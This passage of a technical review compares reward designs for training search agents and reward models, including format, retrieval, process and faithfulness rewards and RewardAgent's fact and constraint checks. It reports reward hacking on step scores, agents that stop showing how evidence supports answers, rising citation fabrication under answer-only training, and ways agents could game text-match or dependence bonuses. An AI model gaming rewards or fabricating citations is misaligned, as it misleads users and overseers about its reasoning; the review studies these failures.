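| 7B instruction-tuned | PPO | 0.385 | 0.370 | – |
| 7B instruction-tuned | GRPO | 0.396 | 0.378 | – |
| 14B base | PPO | 0.479 | 0.459 | – |
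| 14B base | GRPO | 0.462 | 0.491 | – |
| 14B instruction-tuned | PPO | 0.433 | 0.456 | – |
| 14B instruction-tuned | GRPO | 0.446 | 0.471 | – |

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the format reward improved performance in eight of twelve comparisons, covering five of the six base models and three of the six instruction-tuned ones. The gains are less consistent than they conclude, but base models did benefit more often, as they also conclude. This fits their explanation that base models are poor at following the instructions for calling the search engine. The largest gain, for the 3B base model trained with PPO, came mostly from questions that require combining several facts. Its score rose from 0.088 to 0.323 on Bamboogle, a set of such questions, but only from 0.406 to 0.428 on Natural Questions, which has single-fact questions.

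These comparisons aren't fully controlled. The answer-only figures for the 3B and 7B models are identical to those in the *Search-R1* paper, which trained for 500 steps. The new runs lasted up to 600 steps, and those with GRPO used half the learning rate, so some of the GRPO differences may not come from the reward. The large PPO gain at 3B is easier to attribute to the reward because the learning rate was the same. The team also picked the best of four values of λf for each model size, which slightly inflates the measured benefit of the format reward.

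They found that too large a λf lowered accuracy, possibly because the reward then favors correct format over a correct answer. At λf = 0.6, a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.6, while a right answer in a faulty format earns 0.4. Exact match doesn't measure faithfulness, so a format reward could raise accuracy while the reasoning gets worse.

The retrieval reward lowered accuracy in three of four comparisons and raised it by 0.003 in the other. These comparisons used λr = 0.1, the smallest of the three values tried. Larger values lowered accuracy further.

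### Does the answer reward teach good queries?

Jin and colleagues suggest that the retrieval reward is redundant. A good query retrieves text that leads to a right answer, so rewarding right answers already favours good queries. A separate retrieval reward might push the agent away from search patterns that would have worked. They inferred this from accuracy and training curves, without comparing the queries themselves. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) questions the assumption that training on final answers also teaches agents to search well.

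Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, tested the queries directly. They recorded trained agents' searches on 2,000 questions with known supporting documents, then gave the untrained model the same search history at each step and asked it for the next query. After training on answers alone with the Search-R1 method, the agent's queries found 37.23% of the supporting documents, compared with 41.73% for the untrained model's queries. But only 4.20% of the documents returned by the trained agent's queries repeated earlier results, compared with 7.87% for the untrained model's. The answer reward had taught the agent to search more widely but made its individual queries slightly worse.

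Better queries didn't guarantee better answers either. GiGPO, which compares steps taken from similar points in different rollouts, raised the share of supporting documents found from 40.00% to 49.58%. But it also led the agent to search only 1.67 times per question on average, against 2.00 for Search-R1. The two methods had almost the same final accuracy, at 63.50% and 63.98%.

Jin and colleagues' retrieval check was also crude. In the perfume example, the first search is essential because it identifies the singer, but the passage it returns doesn't mention McComb. An agent that stopped there and answered wrongly would earn 0.2, the same as one that never searched. An unrelated passage that happened to contain "McComb, Mississippi" would earn the extra 0.1. The check also suits only short factual answers, which can appear word for word in a source. When the team trained agents to write longer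 answers, it didn't use the retrieval reward.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared several retrieval rewards on a 4B instruction-tuned model, using the same 14,000 questions and training budget for each. It scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference. Training on answers alone gave an average of 51.25. The average rose when the whole rollout received a bonus if a retrieved document contained the answer string. Unlike the bonus in the earlier study, this one applied to right answers too.

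Crediting only the query that found the answer raised the average to 53.51. When the researchers shuffled those credits among rollouts for the same question, the average fell to 50.39, below that of training on answers alone. The highest average, 54.34, came from crediting each query for finding any of the facts needed along the way, such as the singer's name in the perfume question. A retrieval reward can therefore help even if it uses a simple string check, but the benefit depends heavily on which search gets the credit.

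The gain came mainly from finding more evidence. On another 1,200 questions, the best agent found 31.97% of the necessary evidence on average, up from 27.51%. Among rollouts that found the same share of the evidence, its answers were not consistently better than those of the agent rewarded only for its answers.

### ReasonRAG and the value of a step

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, make a stronger case for process rewards. Their system, ReasonRAG, alternates between writing a query, extracting evidence from the results and deciding whether to answer. To score a step t, they continue the attempt from there k times and compute

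Q_t = (1/k) × Σ v(rollout_i) · α^step(rollout_i)

Here v is the correctness of the i-th continuation's final answer, from 0 to 1, step is the total number of steps in that attempt, and α is a number no greater than 1 that discounts long attempts. Suppose α is 0.8. A query that leads to a right answer in two of four continuations, each after two steps, scores 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32. A query that succeeds in three of four, each after five steps, scores 0.75 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.25. The less reliable query scores higher because it takes fewer steps, so the choice of α can change which query ranks first.

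Running every continuation to the end takes a lot of computation, so when the researchers add a new step, they have a judge that has the correct answer rate the attempt so far. In one example, the question is which of two films had the director who died later. The judge gave 15 out of 100 to an attempt that had looked up only the first film's director, on the grounds that it ignored the second film. Another attempt began with the same query and evidence, reached the right answer and scored 88. The formula is meant to estimate how well an attempt would end, but the judge had penalized the first one for being unfinished. Scores from later steps feed back into earlier ones, which may correct some of these errors.

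ReasonRAG collects its training data with Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the question and builds a tree of possible next steps, mostly exploring branches with high scores or few visits. GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the one being trained, writes the steps. ReasonRAG then pairs better and worse next steps and drops pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.01, leaving 13,289 pairs from 4,603 questions. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred step more likely relative to the rejected one.

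| Training of the ReasonRAG agent | Average exact match, five question sets |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Imitating the preferred steps | 23.9% |
| Outcome reward, 5,000 questions | 21.3% |
| Outcome reward, 10,000 questions | 32.0% |
| Process preferences, about 5,000 questions | 34.5% |

Zhang and colleagues also report a lead over Search-R1, which scored 32.8% after training on 90,000 questions. That comparison is weaker evidence than the table because they ran a released Search-R1 model with a different retriever from the one used in its training. In the table, training on 5,000 questions with the outcome reward left the agent slightly worse than before, while training with the process preferences added 12.5 points. Imitating GPT-4o's preferred steps added only 1.9 points, so access to a stronger model's work doesn't by itself explain the gain from the preference pairs, which also showed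 the agent steps to avoid.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in much more than their use of process or outcome rewards, though the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper is about which of those is better.

| | Retrieval reward study | ReasonRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the added score | Answer string in the retrieved text | Estimated success from this step, discounted for length |
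| What gets the credit | The whole rollout | One next step, compared with another |
| Source of the training attempts | The model in training | GPT-4o |
| Training questions | About 90,000 | 4,603 |

Both results can therefore be right. A score based on matching strings may add little when there is plenty of data for training on the answer reward, and a better estimate of each step's value may help a lot when data are scarce. The ReasonRAG figures fit this explanation. The process-trained agent beat outcome training by 13.2 points at 5,000 questions, but by only 2.5 points when outcome training used 10,000. Neither study tested whether the lead would disappear with 90,000.

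The documents available to the agents also differed. Jin and colleagues used the 2018 Wikipedia copy as it was, while Zhang and colleagues added material relevant to their questions. Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 copy lacked necessary documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. An agent being trained with Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory. For 866 of those, only some rollouts were correct, so the answer reward reinforced the searches in the correct rollouts even though those searches couldn't have found all the evidence. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between training methods.

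With the fuller collection, Zhao and colleagues compared the plain answer reward with three ways of crediting individual steps. They left out methods that rely on a stronger model, such as ReasonRAG. The answer reward came first in three of five combinations of model and tag format, which shows that step-level credit isn't generally better. One of the three step-level methods, which rewards each search for raising the model's probability of the correct answer, averaged 49.12% on one model and 29.70% on another.

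### Using step rewards only to explore

When step scores and final success conflict, a developer can use the step scores to find new behaviour and the outcome to decide what to keep. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this Reward-Swap Policy Optimization. The step scores come from a reward model based on a 3B language model. It scores each step between −1 and 1, and is trained so that the scores in a rollout add up to the rollout's final reward. The reward model needs no human labels for steps, but its scores are only estimates of which steps mattered.

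The method repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current agent and train the copy for three updates on the step scores.
2. Let the copy attempt a batch of tasks, then replace the step scores of those attempts with their outcome rewards.
3. Train the original agent for three updates on outcome rewards, with seven eighths of the data from its own attempts and one eighth from the copy's most successful ones.
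4. Discard the copy and its attempts, and start again.

This method adds the step scores only to the reward of a temporary copy of the agent, so the original agent's goal stays the same. Potential-based rewards also preserve the original goal, but they do so because the added rewards cancel out. Since this method leaves the outcome reward unchanged, any flaw in that reward remains.

The researchers tested it on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In WebShop, they also trained an agent with GRPO on the step scores alone. Its average step score rose steadily while its success rate rose and then fell, which is reward hacking. The table gives success rates for a 1.5B model, averaged over three runs.

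| Training method | WebShop, outcome only | WebShop, reward swap | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, reward swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.1% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| GiGPO | 67.4% | 75.3% | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| PPO | 57.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% | 76.6% |

A 7B model also improved in all six comparisons, by 1.8 to 6.5 points. Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but all twelve comparisons across the two model sizes showed improvement.

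Under the paper's settings, each cycle of the method takes 896 new attempts, including those by the copy, compared with 384 for three ordinary GRPO updates. A test on WebShop suggests that the extra attempts don't explain the gains. When the researchers kept the whole procedure but trained the copy on outcome rewards instead of step scores, success was 64.1%, about the same as ordinary GRPO's 65.1% and below the 70.6% with step scores.

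The benefit also depends on limiting the copy's training. In a separate set of WebShop runs, ordinary GRPO, which trains on outcomes alone, succeeded on 61.7% of tasks and the reward swap on 66.4%. When the researchers trained the copy for five or ten updates per cycle instead of three, success fell to 61.7%. Liu and colleagues describe the method as robust to errors in the step scores. It still reached 64.1% with a little random noise added, but with more noise it fell to 60.9%, slightly below ordinary GRPO.

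## Search agents rewarded for reasoning that follows the evidence

Jin and colleagues' format reward checks only that a search agent puts its thoughts inside the right tags. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the thoughts with the passages the agent had retrieved. The agent trained with the format reward was slightly more accurate than plain Search-R1, but its written reasoning used the evidence far less often. The paper then introduces VERITAS, a training method that adds small rewards for faithful reasoning, and reports gains in both faithfulness and accuracy. On a different task, *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found that a faithfulness reward made no measurable difference.

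### Three links in a rollout

Xu and colleagues measure faithfulness at three links in a search agent's rollout.

Think-search faithfulness means that a search query follows from the thought before it. In one rollout, Search-R1 had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. It wrote that it needed to find out who she was and what title her husband held, and its next query, "Louisa Goldman's husband's title", followed from that thought.

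Information-think faithfulness measures whether the agent's next thought uses what the search returned. The same search found a biography of the banker Walter Sachs, which names his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent then wrote that there was no information about Louisa Goldman's husband, so it failed this test. It said it would try a different approach but repeated its query word for word, then answered "partner", which was her son Walter's position.

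Think-answer faithfulness is whether an agent's answer follows from its last thought. In one example, an agent was asked which genre Wim Schuhmacher is associated with. It ended its reasoning with parapsychology and something called "Real Time Part", but answered "reality television".

The researchers scored each link in two ways, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and once with either an entailment model, which tests whether one text implies another, or a text match, which checks whether the answer's wording appears in the last thought. The table gives Search-R1's scores on Natural Questions. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

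| Link | Scorers | Scores | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-search | Judge, entailment model | 0.935, 0.951 | 94.7% | 0.058 |
| Information-think | Judge, VERITAS reward model | 0.685, 0.712 | 88.0% | 0.689 |
| Think-answer | Text match, entailment model | 0.808, 0.583 | 75.6% | 0.456 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the low kappa for queries to high chance agreement, since nearly all queries pass. This can't be the full explanation, because 94.7% agreement at those pass rates should give a kappa of about 0.5. The reported agreement and kappa may come from different subsets of the data.

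The scorers are also more lenient than the definitions. By definition, a faithful thought must be a valid summary of the new evidence or a valid deduction from it, but the judge's prompt requires only that the reasoning "considers the retrieved information". A thought that mentions a passage but misreads it could pass. The text match accepts any last thought that contains the answer, even if that thought gives no argument for it.

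### Reasoning under the format reward

The researchers applied these measures to published agents, including the 7B version of Search-R1 and the version that Jin and colleagues trained with a format reward. The table uses the judge for queries and evidence, and the text match for answers.

| Measure | Natural Questions, answer only | Natural Questions, with format | HotpotQA, answer only | HotpotQA, with format |
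|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.480 | 0.488 | 0.433 | 0.436 |
| Think-search | 0.935 | 0.906 | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| Information-think | 0.685 | 0.241 | 0.564 | 0.236 |
| Think-answer | 0.808 | 0.032 | 0.774 | 0.122 |

A developer who tracked only accuracy and format would have preferred the second agent. But on Natural Questions, its last thought contained the answer only 3.2% of the time, compared with 80.8% for plain Search-R1. Its queries still followed sensibly from its thoughts. This suggests that the agent kept stating what to look up but stopped recording what it had found. An agent that writes "I now have enough information" and then gives the right answer gets full scores for format and accuracy, but fails both measures that collapsed.

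The agent was probably still using the passages. A 7B model trained by reinforcement learning without search answers 29.7% of Natural Questions correctly, far below this agent's 48.8%, so much of the agent's accuracy must come from retrieved text. But the agent stopped writing out how the evidence led to its answer, which a user would need to check the answer. Neither reward measured this explanation, so the agent could drop it without losing reward.

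The comparison uses one published model per reward, and the two training runs differed in length, so the format reward may not have caused the whole drop. DeSA-7B, the agent from *Beyond Outcome Reward*, learns searching and answering separately. It also scored low on information-think faithfulness, at 0.255, with an exact match score of 0.468.

### The VERITAS reward

VERITAS adds two of the three faithfulness scores to the answer reward:

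R = 0.9 × R_answer + 0.05 × R_information-think + 0.02 × R_think-answer

R_answer is Search-R1's exact-match reward. The think-search score, which was already high, has a weight of zero. If each faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.07 and a right one earns at least 0.9, so the added rewards can't make a wrong answer outrank a right one, whereas the larger format weights could. VERITAS trains with PPO, which doesn't rescale rewards within a group as GRPO does, so the bonuses stay small next to the answer reward. In tests, raising both faithfulness weights above 0.05 lowered accuracy.

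Scoring R_information-think requires a judgment on every thought that follows a search, in every training rollout. Using a large commercial model for this would be slow and expensive, so the researchers distilled one by training a smaller model to reproduce its verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first labelled about 27,000 examples. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 24,000 of them, which raised its agreement with Claude on the other 3,000 from 75.3% to 89.9%. There was little room left to improve, since Claude agreed with its own earlier labels 92.0% of the time when asked again. One of the paper's authors also labelled 100 examples and agreed with the distilled model on 91.

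The policy was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the same retriever, Wikipedia copy, learning rate and batch size as Search-R1. Rewarding the use of evidence from the start made the policy explore less, so the researchers also used a curriculum that introduces this reward later.

### What improved

According to the paper's abstract, information-think faithfulness improved by about 14% and think-answer faithfulness by about 7.7%. These are relative increases. In absolute terms, the first score rose about 9 percentage points, from 0.608 to between 0.693 and 0.697 depending on the version of the reward, and the second rose about 6 points, from 0.808 to 0.870. Average exact match over seven question sets rose from 0.431 to between 0.445 and 0.447.

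An earlier version of the paper, with lower accuracy figures, gives results for each question set and each reward. One set, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions but counts for a seventh of the average, so the last column leaves it out.

| Reward | Average exact match, seven sets | Average without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Answer and think-answer | 0.412 | 0.429 |
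| Answer and information-think | 0.437 | 0.446 |
| All three | 0.434 | 0.431 |

Nearly all the harm from the think-answer reward comes from 15 Bamboogle questions. On the other six sets, it made almost no difference by itself, but adding it to the information-think reward removed that reward's gain and didn't reliably raise think-answer faithfulness. The useful part of VERITAS seems to be the information-think reward, which rewards using the evidence. The think-answer reward may not help because an agent can satisfy its text match by writing the answer one line early, which adds nothing to its reasoning.

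### Is the evaluation independent of the reward?

Xu and colleagues addressed the risk of circular evaluation in their revised paper of May 2026. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the published agents, whereas the reward model had learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This separation covers the diagnosis of older agents such as Search-R1. For the agents trained with VERITAS, however, the trained reward model evaluated information-think faithfulness, according to the paper's limitations section. The 9-point gain therefore appears to have been measured by the same reward model that the policy was trained to score well on. The think-answer gain has a similar problem because the text match was both the reward and the measure.

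The two scorers' results on the older agents indicate how much this could matter. On plain Search-R1, the reward model's average score was 2.7 points higher than the judge's. On the format-trained agent, whose thoughts looked different, the gap was 9.8 points, and agreement on individual thoughts fell from 88.0% to 73.2%. If a policy's style drifts during training, its score from the reward model could therefore rise by several points without any rise in the judge's score. The improvement may still be real, and the higher accuracy, which was checked separately, is some evidence that the reward did no harm. Settling the question would require people or an unrelated judge to score rollouts from both agents without knowing which agent produced them.

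### A medical agent with separate scorers

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, kept the two roles apart. Their agent, also built on a 7B Qwen2.5 model, searches clinical guidelines, a drug database and research abstracts. It then lists its evidence as separate claims, each with a citation, before answering. A small entailment model provides the faithfulness reward, r_faith. If every claim's own citation supports it with a probability above 0.7, r_faith is the average of those probabilities. If any claim falls short, r_faith is −0.5. The full reward is

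R = r_acc × [1 if r_faith > 0, otherwise 0] + 0.5 × r_faith + 0.2 × r_valid + 0.1 × r_concise

where r_acc is 1 for a right answer, r_valid is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and r_concise is a penalty for many searches. The bracket is a gate on the credit for accuracy. The next table shows its effect, leaving out the two search terms and assuming an average support of 0.9 when all claims pass.

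| Rollout | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all claims supported | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Right answer, one claim unsupported | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Wrong answer, all claims supported | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wrong answer, one claim unsupported | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The gate makes a wrong answer with an honest justification score higher than a right answer with an invented one, reversing the order they would have without it. In VERITAS, by contrast, a right answer keeps its full credit however poor the reasoning is.

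GPT-5.5 judged the results on 800 questions. The fabrication rate is the share of claims with no citation or with one that doesn't support them.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then reinforcement learning on answers alone | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Training on answers alone made the agent more accurate but nearly doubled its fabrication rate. The increase in fabrication would not have been visible in an average of five quality scores. The score for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82 out of 5, but gains in correctness, relevance and consistency raised the average from 3.42 to 3.65.

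This is stronger evidence than the VERITAS figures because the model that gave the reward didn't measure the result. A second judge from another company confirmed the pattern, and physicians' ratings agreed with GPT-5.5's (kappa 0.82). The reward and the fabrication rate both depend on whether a citation supports its claim, so Chen and colleagues also compared the agent's claims with physicians' lists of the evidence each answer needed. Overlap with these lists, which the reward didn't use, was 82.6 out of 100 for the full reward and 58.7 for training on answers alone.

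### Why2Speak and a reward for depending on the reasoning

Mendi and Bent studied an assistant in a group conversation that must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It might, for example, need to correct a wrong deadline that the group has accepted. Speaking is right at only about 13% of the points. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, reasons in writing and then outputs a single token for its decision. They trained it with GRPO on the reward

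r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

The value of dep is 1 if the agent's decision changes when its reasoning is cut off partway and it is asked to decide again, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision earns 1.3 if dep is 1 and 1 if dep is 0. The idea is that if removing part of the reasoning doesn't change the decision, that part didn't contribute to it.

But a decision can change for reasons unrelated to the content of the missing text. The untrained model speaks at almost every opportunity when its reasoning is switched off, including 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent, and disturbing the reasoning pushes it towards that behaviour. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. An agent can therefore earn the bonus by becoming more sensitive to any interruption, without making better use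 of its reasons. The formula also favours late conclusions, because an agent gets the bonus if it changes its mind in the last lines but not if it finds the decisive reason early and sticks to it.

Mendi and Bent's own test corrects for the effect of interruption. They subtract the share of decisions changed by the cut from the share changed by the filler. If the remaining half of the reasoning matters, it should preserve some decisions that filler changes, making the difference positive. The difference was 0.126 for the untrained model. They then trained three agents with each reward, varying only the random seed within each group of three.

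| Seed | Reward for correct decisions | Reward with dependence bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

The bonus appeared to help a lot with seed 2 but to hurt with seed 3. Scores averaged 0.084 with the bonus and 0.029 without it, but that difference is about as large as its standard error, so three runs per reward can't show that the bonus helped. All six trained agents scored below the untrained model. Training also hardly changed the quality of the decisions. On a score that weights speaking and silence equally, the untrained model got 0.536, the agent rewarded for correct decisions got 0.520, and agents trained with two versions of the bonus got 0.549 and 0.500.

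A weak training signal may have contributed. In the original set-up, about 15 of every 16 groups had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. A longer run with larger, more varied groups cut that share to about 3 in 16, but decisions did not improve.

### Grounded text and reasoning that matters

VERITAS and Why2Speak use "faithfulness" for different properties. VERITAS compares a thought with the passage before it to check whether the thought reflects that passage. An agent can score well even if it chose its answer from memory and wrote the thought afterwards. Why2Speak tests whether the reasoning influences the decision by changing the reasoning and observing whether the decision changes. This reveals little about whether the reasoning is sound.

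The tasks also differ. A judge can check each of a search agent's thoughts against the passages the agent retrieved, and the answer can be any name or date. The Why2Speak agent retrieves nothing and chooses between two options, defaulting to one whenever its reasoning breaks off. The failure of Why2Speak's bonus is therefore weak evidence against rewarding search agents for using evidence. The variation between seeds in Why2Speak's results is more relevant to VERITAS, whose gain of about 1.5 points in accuracy could also depend on the run.

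Chen and colleagues tested how much search agents relied on retrieved passages by replacing the passages with irrelevant text and measuring accuracy again. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the agent trained with the full reward and by only 5 for the agent rewarded for answers alone, which had evidently been answering largely from memory. The faithfulness reward had therefore made the answers depend more on the evidence, in addition to improving the citations. Because the test altered only the passages, it did not show how much the written reasoning contributed to the answers. Chen and colleagues say their method can enforce only that claims are grounded in evidence.

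## RewardAgent and the tests of reward models for agents

VERITAS and MedAgent-R1 use models built only to check the use of evidence. Most reward models instead learn from people's choices between answers and give a single score for overall quality. Such a model can rate a false but well-written answer above a true one. RewardAgent, a system from Tsinghua University, adds checks on facts and instructions to the preference score. It picks the better answer more often than the preference model alone and produces better training data. However, a reward model that is good at picking answers isn't always good for training. In one experiment, two judges had almost the same benchmark score, but the model trained with one kept improving while the model trained with the other got much worse.

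### What preference training leaves out

Developers usually train a preference model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores r of answers A and B into a probability that people choose A:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people chose are likely to win.

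Preference data record which answer people chose, but not why. If people tend to choose longer and more polished answers, a reward model can predict many of their choices by scoring length and polish. A wrong date in the fourth paragraph may not have affected anyone's choice, and a model that only reads the answer can't look the date up. Reward models also have trouble judging exact constraints, such as a word limit, though a few lines of code can check them.

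*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured both weaknesses. On the chat questions of RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is correct, the preference model ArmoRM picked the correct answer 76.7% of the time when the two were similar in style. That fell to 34.6%, worse than chance, when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. A preference model about nine times as large picked the correct answer 25.1% of the time in that harder case. On IFBench, a set of 444 pairs built for the paper, ArmoRM picked the answer that followed all the instructions 72.3% of the time when the other answer broke at least three, but only 59.5% of the time when it broke just one.

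### How RewardAgent scores an answer

RewardAgent keeps ArmoRM's preference score and adds up to two others.

1. A router reads the prompt and decides whether it needs a fact check, a constraint check, both or neither. The router is a language model with a short description of each check.
2. The fact checker compares two answers. It finds the main point on which they contradict each other, writes a search query about it, gathers evidence from Google or from a language model's memory, and scores both answers.
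3. The constraint checker lists the hard constraints in the prompt, such as length, format or forbidden words. It writes a small Python program for each and runs it on the answer. If a program crashes, the model rewrites it using the error message. The score is the share of constraints that the answer meets.
4. The final step adds the scores together.

The combined reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

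r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y), summed over the checks i in A_x

where r_RM is the preference score, a_i is the score from check i, and A_x is the set of checks chosen by the router. Peng and colleagues set λ and every w_i to 1.

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and wants an answer of at most 20 words with no commas. Answer A is an elegant 60-word paragraph without commas that gives 1887, the year construction began. Answer B is "The Eiffel Tower opened in May 1889." The preference scores in this example are invented.

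| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Facts | 0 | 1 |
| Constraints | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 1.3 | 2.5 |

If the router called neither check, A would win on the preference model's score alone. If it called only the constraint check, B would win by 1.5 to 1.3. With the full sum, B wins by a wide margin.

Because the checks are added to the preference score, a high enough preference score can make up for a false claim. How high depends on the scales. If ArmoRM were replaced by a preference model whose scores ranged over tens of points, checks worth one point each would hardly matter. The scale of the fact score is also unclear. The paper's text gives it as 0 to 1, but the prompt specifies a number from 1 to 10. If those numbers enter the sum unchanged, breaking every constraint lowers the reward by no more than a one-point drop in the fact score would.

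### What the checks add

The researchers built one version of RewardAgent on GPT-4o mini and another on Llama3-8B, with a small coding model to write the constraint programs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each scorer picked the better answer. The JudgeBench results cover only its questions about knowledge. The average counts the two RM-Bench settings separately.

| Scorer | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | IFBench | Average |
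|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 62.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 60.5 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 56.1 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 83.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| RewardAgent, Llama3-8B | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 66.9 | 63.2 |
| RewardAgent, GPT-4o mini | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 75.5 | 72.5 |

GPT-4o mini was a poor judge by itself but did well when it had to find a contradiction and check it. On average, RewardAgent beat DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

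These figures come from the version that uses the language model's own memory as evidence. When the GPT-4o mini version used Google instead, its average fell to 70.3%, and its JudgeBench score fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results may be the cause. However, a checker that relies on memory can't correct an error it shares with the answer, and the average doesn't show this drawback.

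To measure each checker's contribution, the researchers replaced it with a single prompt asking the same language model to score the answer. They also tried choosing the right checker for each benchmark by hand. The table shows results for the GPT-4o mini version.

| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Fact checker replaced | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
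| Constraint checker replaced | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Both replaced | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Checker chosen by hand | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

Each checker helps mainly with the kind of error it was built to catch. This is good evidence for scoring facts and constraints separately, since the replacement used the same language model and still added a score. An unneeded check can also lower accuracy, as RM-Bench accuracy rose slightly without the constraint checker. Routing mattered far more for the Llama version, which scored 52.9% on JudgeBench with its own router and 73.1% with the checker chosen by hand. Bad routing therefore removed nearly all the benefit of a good fact checker. *ARM-Thinker*, a later reward model for images and documents, learns when to call its tools through reinforcement learning.

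Peng and colleagues don't measure how much computation the checks take. They argue that looking up only the point where two answers differ takes fewer searches than verifying every claim. Even so, a prompt with three hard constraints needs about nine language-model calls for one pair of answers: one for routing, four for the facts, one to list the constraints and three to write the programs. Other answers to the same prompt can reuse the programs, but each new pair needs its own fact check.

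### From better choices to a better model

A reward model can improve results without any training by choosing the best of several answers. Peng and colleagues generated 32 answers per prompt with Llama3-8B and another 32 with GPT-4o. RewardAgent chose better answers than ArmoRM on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and on IFEval and CELLO, two sets of instructions with constraints. Choosing the checker by hand improved the results further.

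The researchers then used the Llama version to prepare training data for Zephyr-7B. For each prompt, they marked the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They trained Zephyr-7B on these pairs with DPO, the method used for ReasonRAG. One dataset contained answers from various models, and the other contained eight answers from Zephyr-7B itself to each of 20,000 prompts.

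| Training pairs | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| Various models, chosen by ArmoRM | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| Various models, chosen by RewardAgent | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Own answers, chosen by ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| Own answers, chosen by RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 |

Training on ArmoRM's choices made the model better at following instructions but worse at TriviaQA. RewardAgent's choices avoided that loss. RewardAgent led on all seven of the paper's tests when the answers came from the model itself, but on only four when they came from various models.

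The IFEval result is less independent evidence than the TriviaQA result because IFEval tests the same kind of constraint that RewardAgent's programs check. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing new answers and can learn which false claims the fact checker accepts. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether this happens, and they scored single replies, not rollouts with tool calls.

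### Judging single answers

Three newer benchmarks test reward models on increasingly large pieces of work. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses single answers, *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses single steps of an agent's task, and Plan-RewardBench, from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses whole rollouts. RecRM-Bench tests reward models for recommender agents.

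| | RewardBench 2 | Agent-RewardBench | Plan-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,865 | 1,136 | 1,171 |
| Task | Usually best of four | Better of two | Better of two |
| Score by chance | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Best score in the paper | 84.1% | 61.6% | 70.0% |
| Median of the models listed | 76.1% | 52.2% | 67.0% |

RewardBench 2 lists only its top 21 models, so its median is higher than that of reward models in general.

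About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished questions from real users. The researchers checked that no prompts overlapped with twenty common tests of language models, since a reward model might have seen those tests in training. They used different methods to produce wrong answers across the benchmark's six areas.

| Area | Items | How the researchers made and checked the answers |
|---|---|---|
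| Factuality | 475 | Models answered normally or with instructions to insert subtle errors, and two judges had to agree on which answers were accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Programs tested constraints such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | Models voted on the right answer, and the researchers checked every item |
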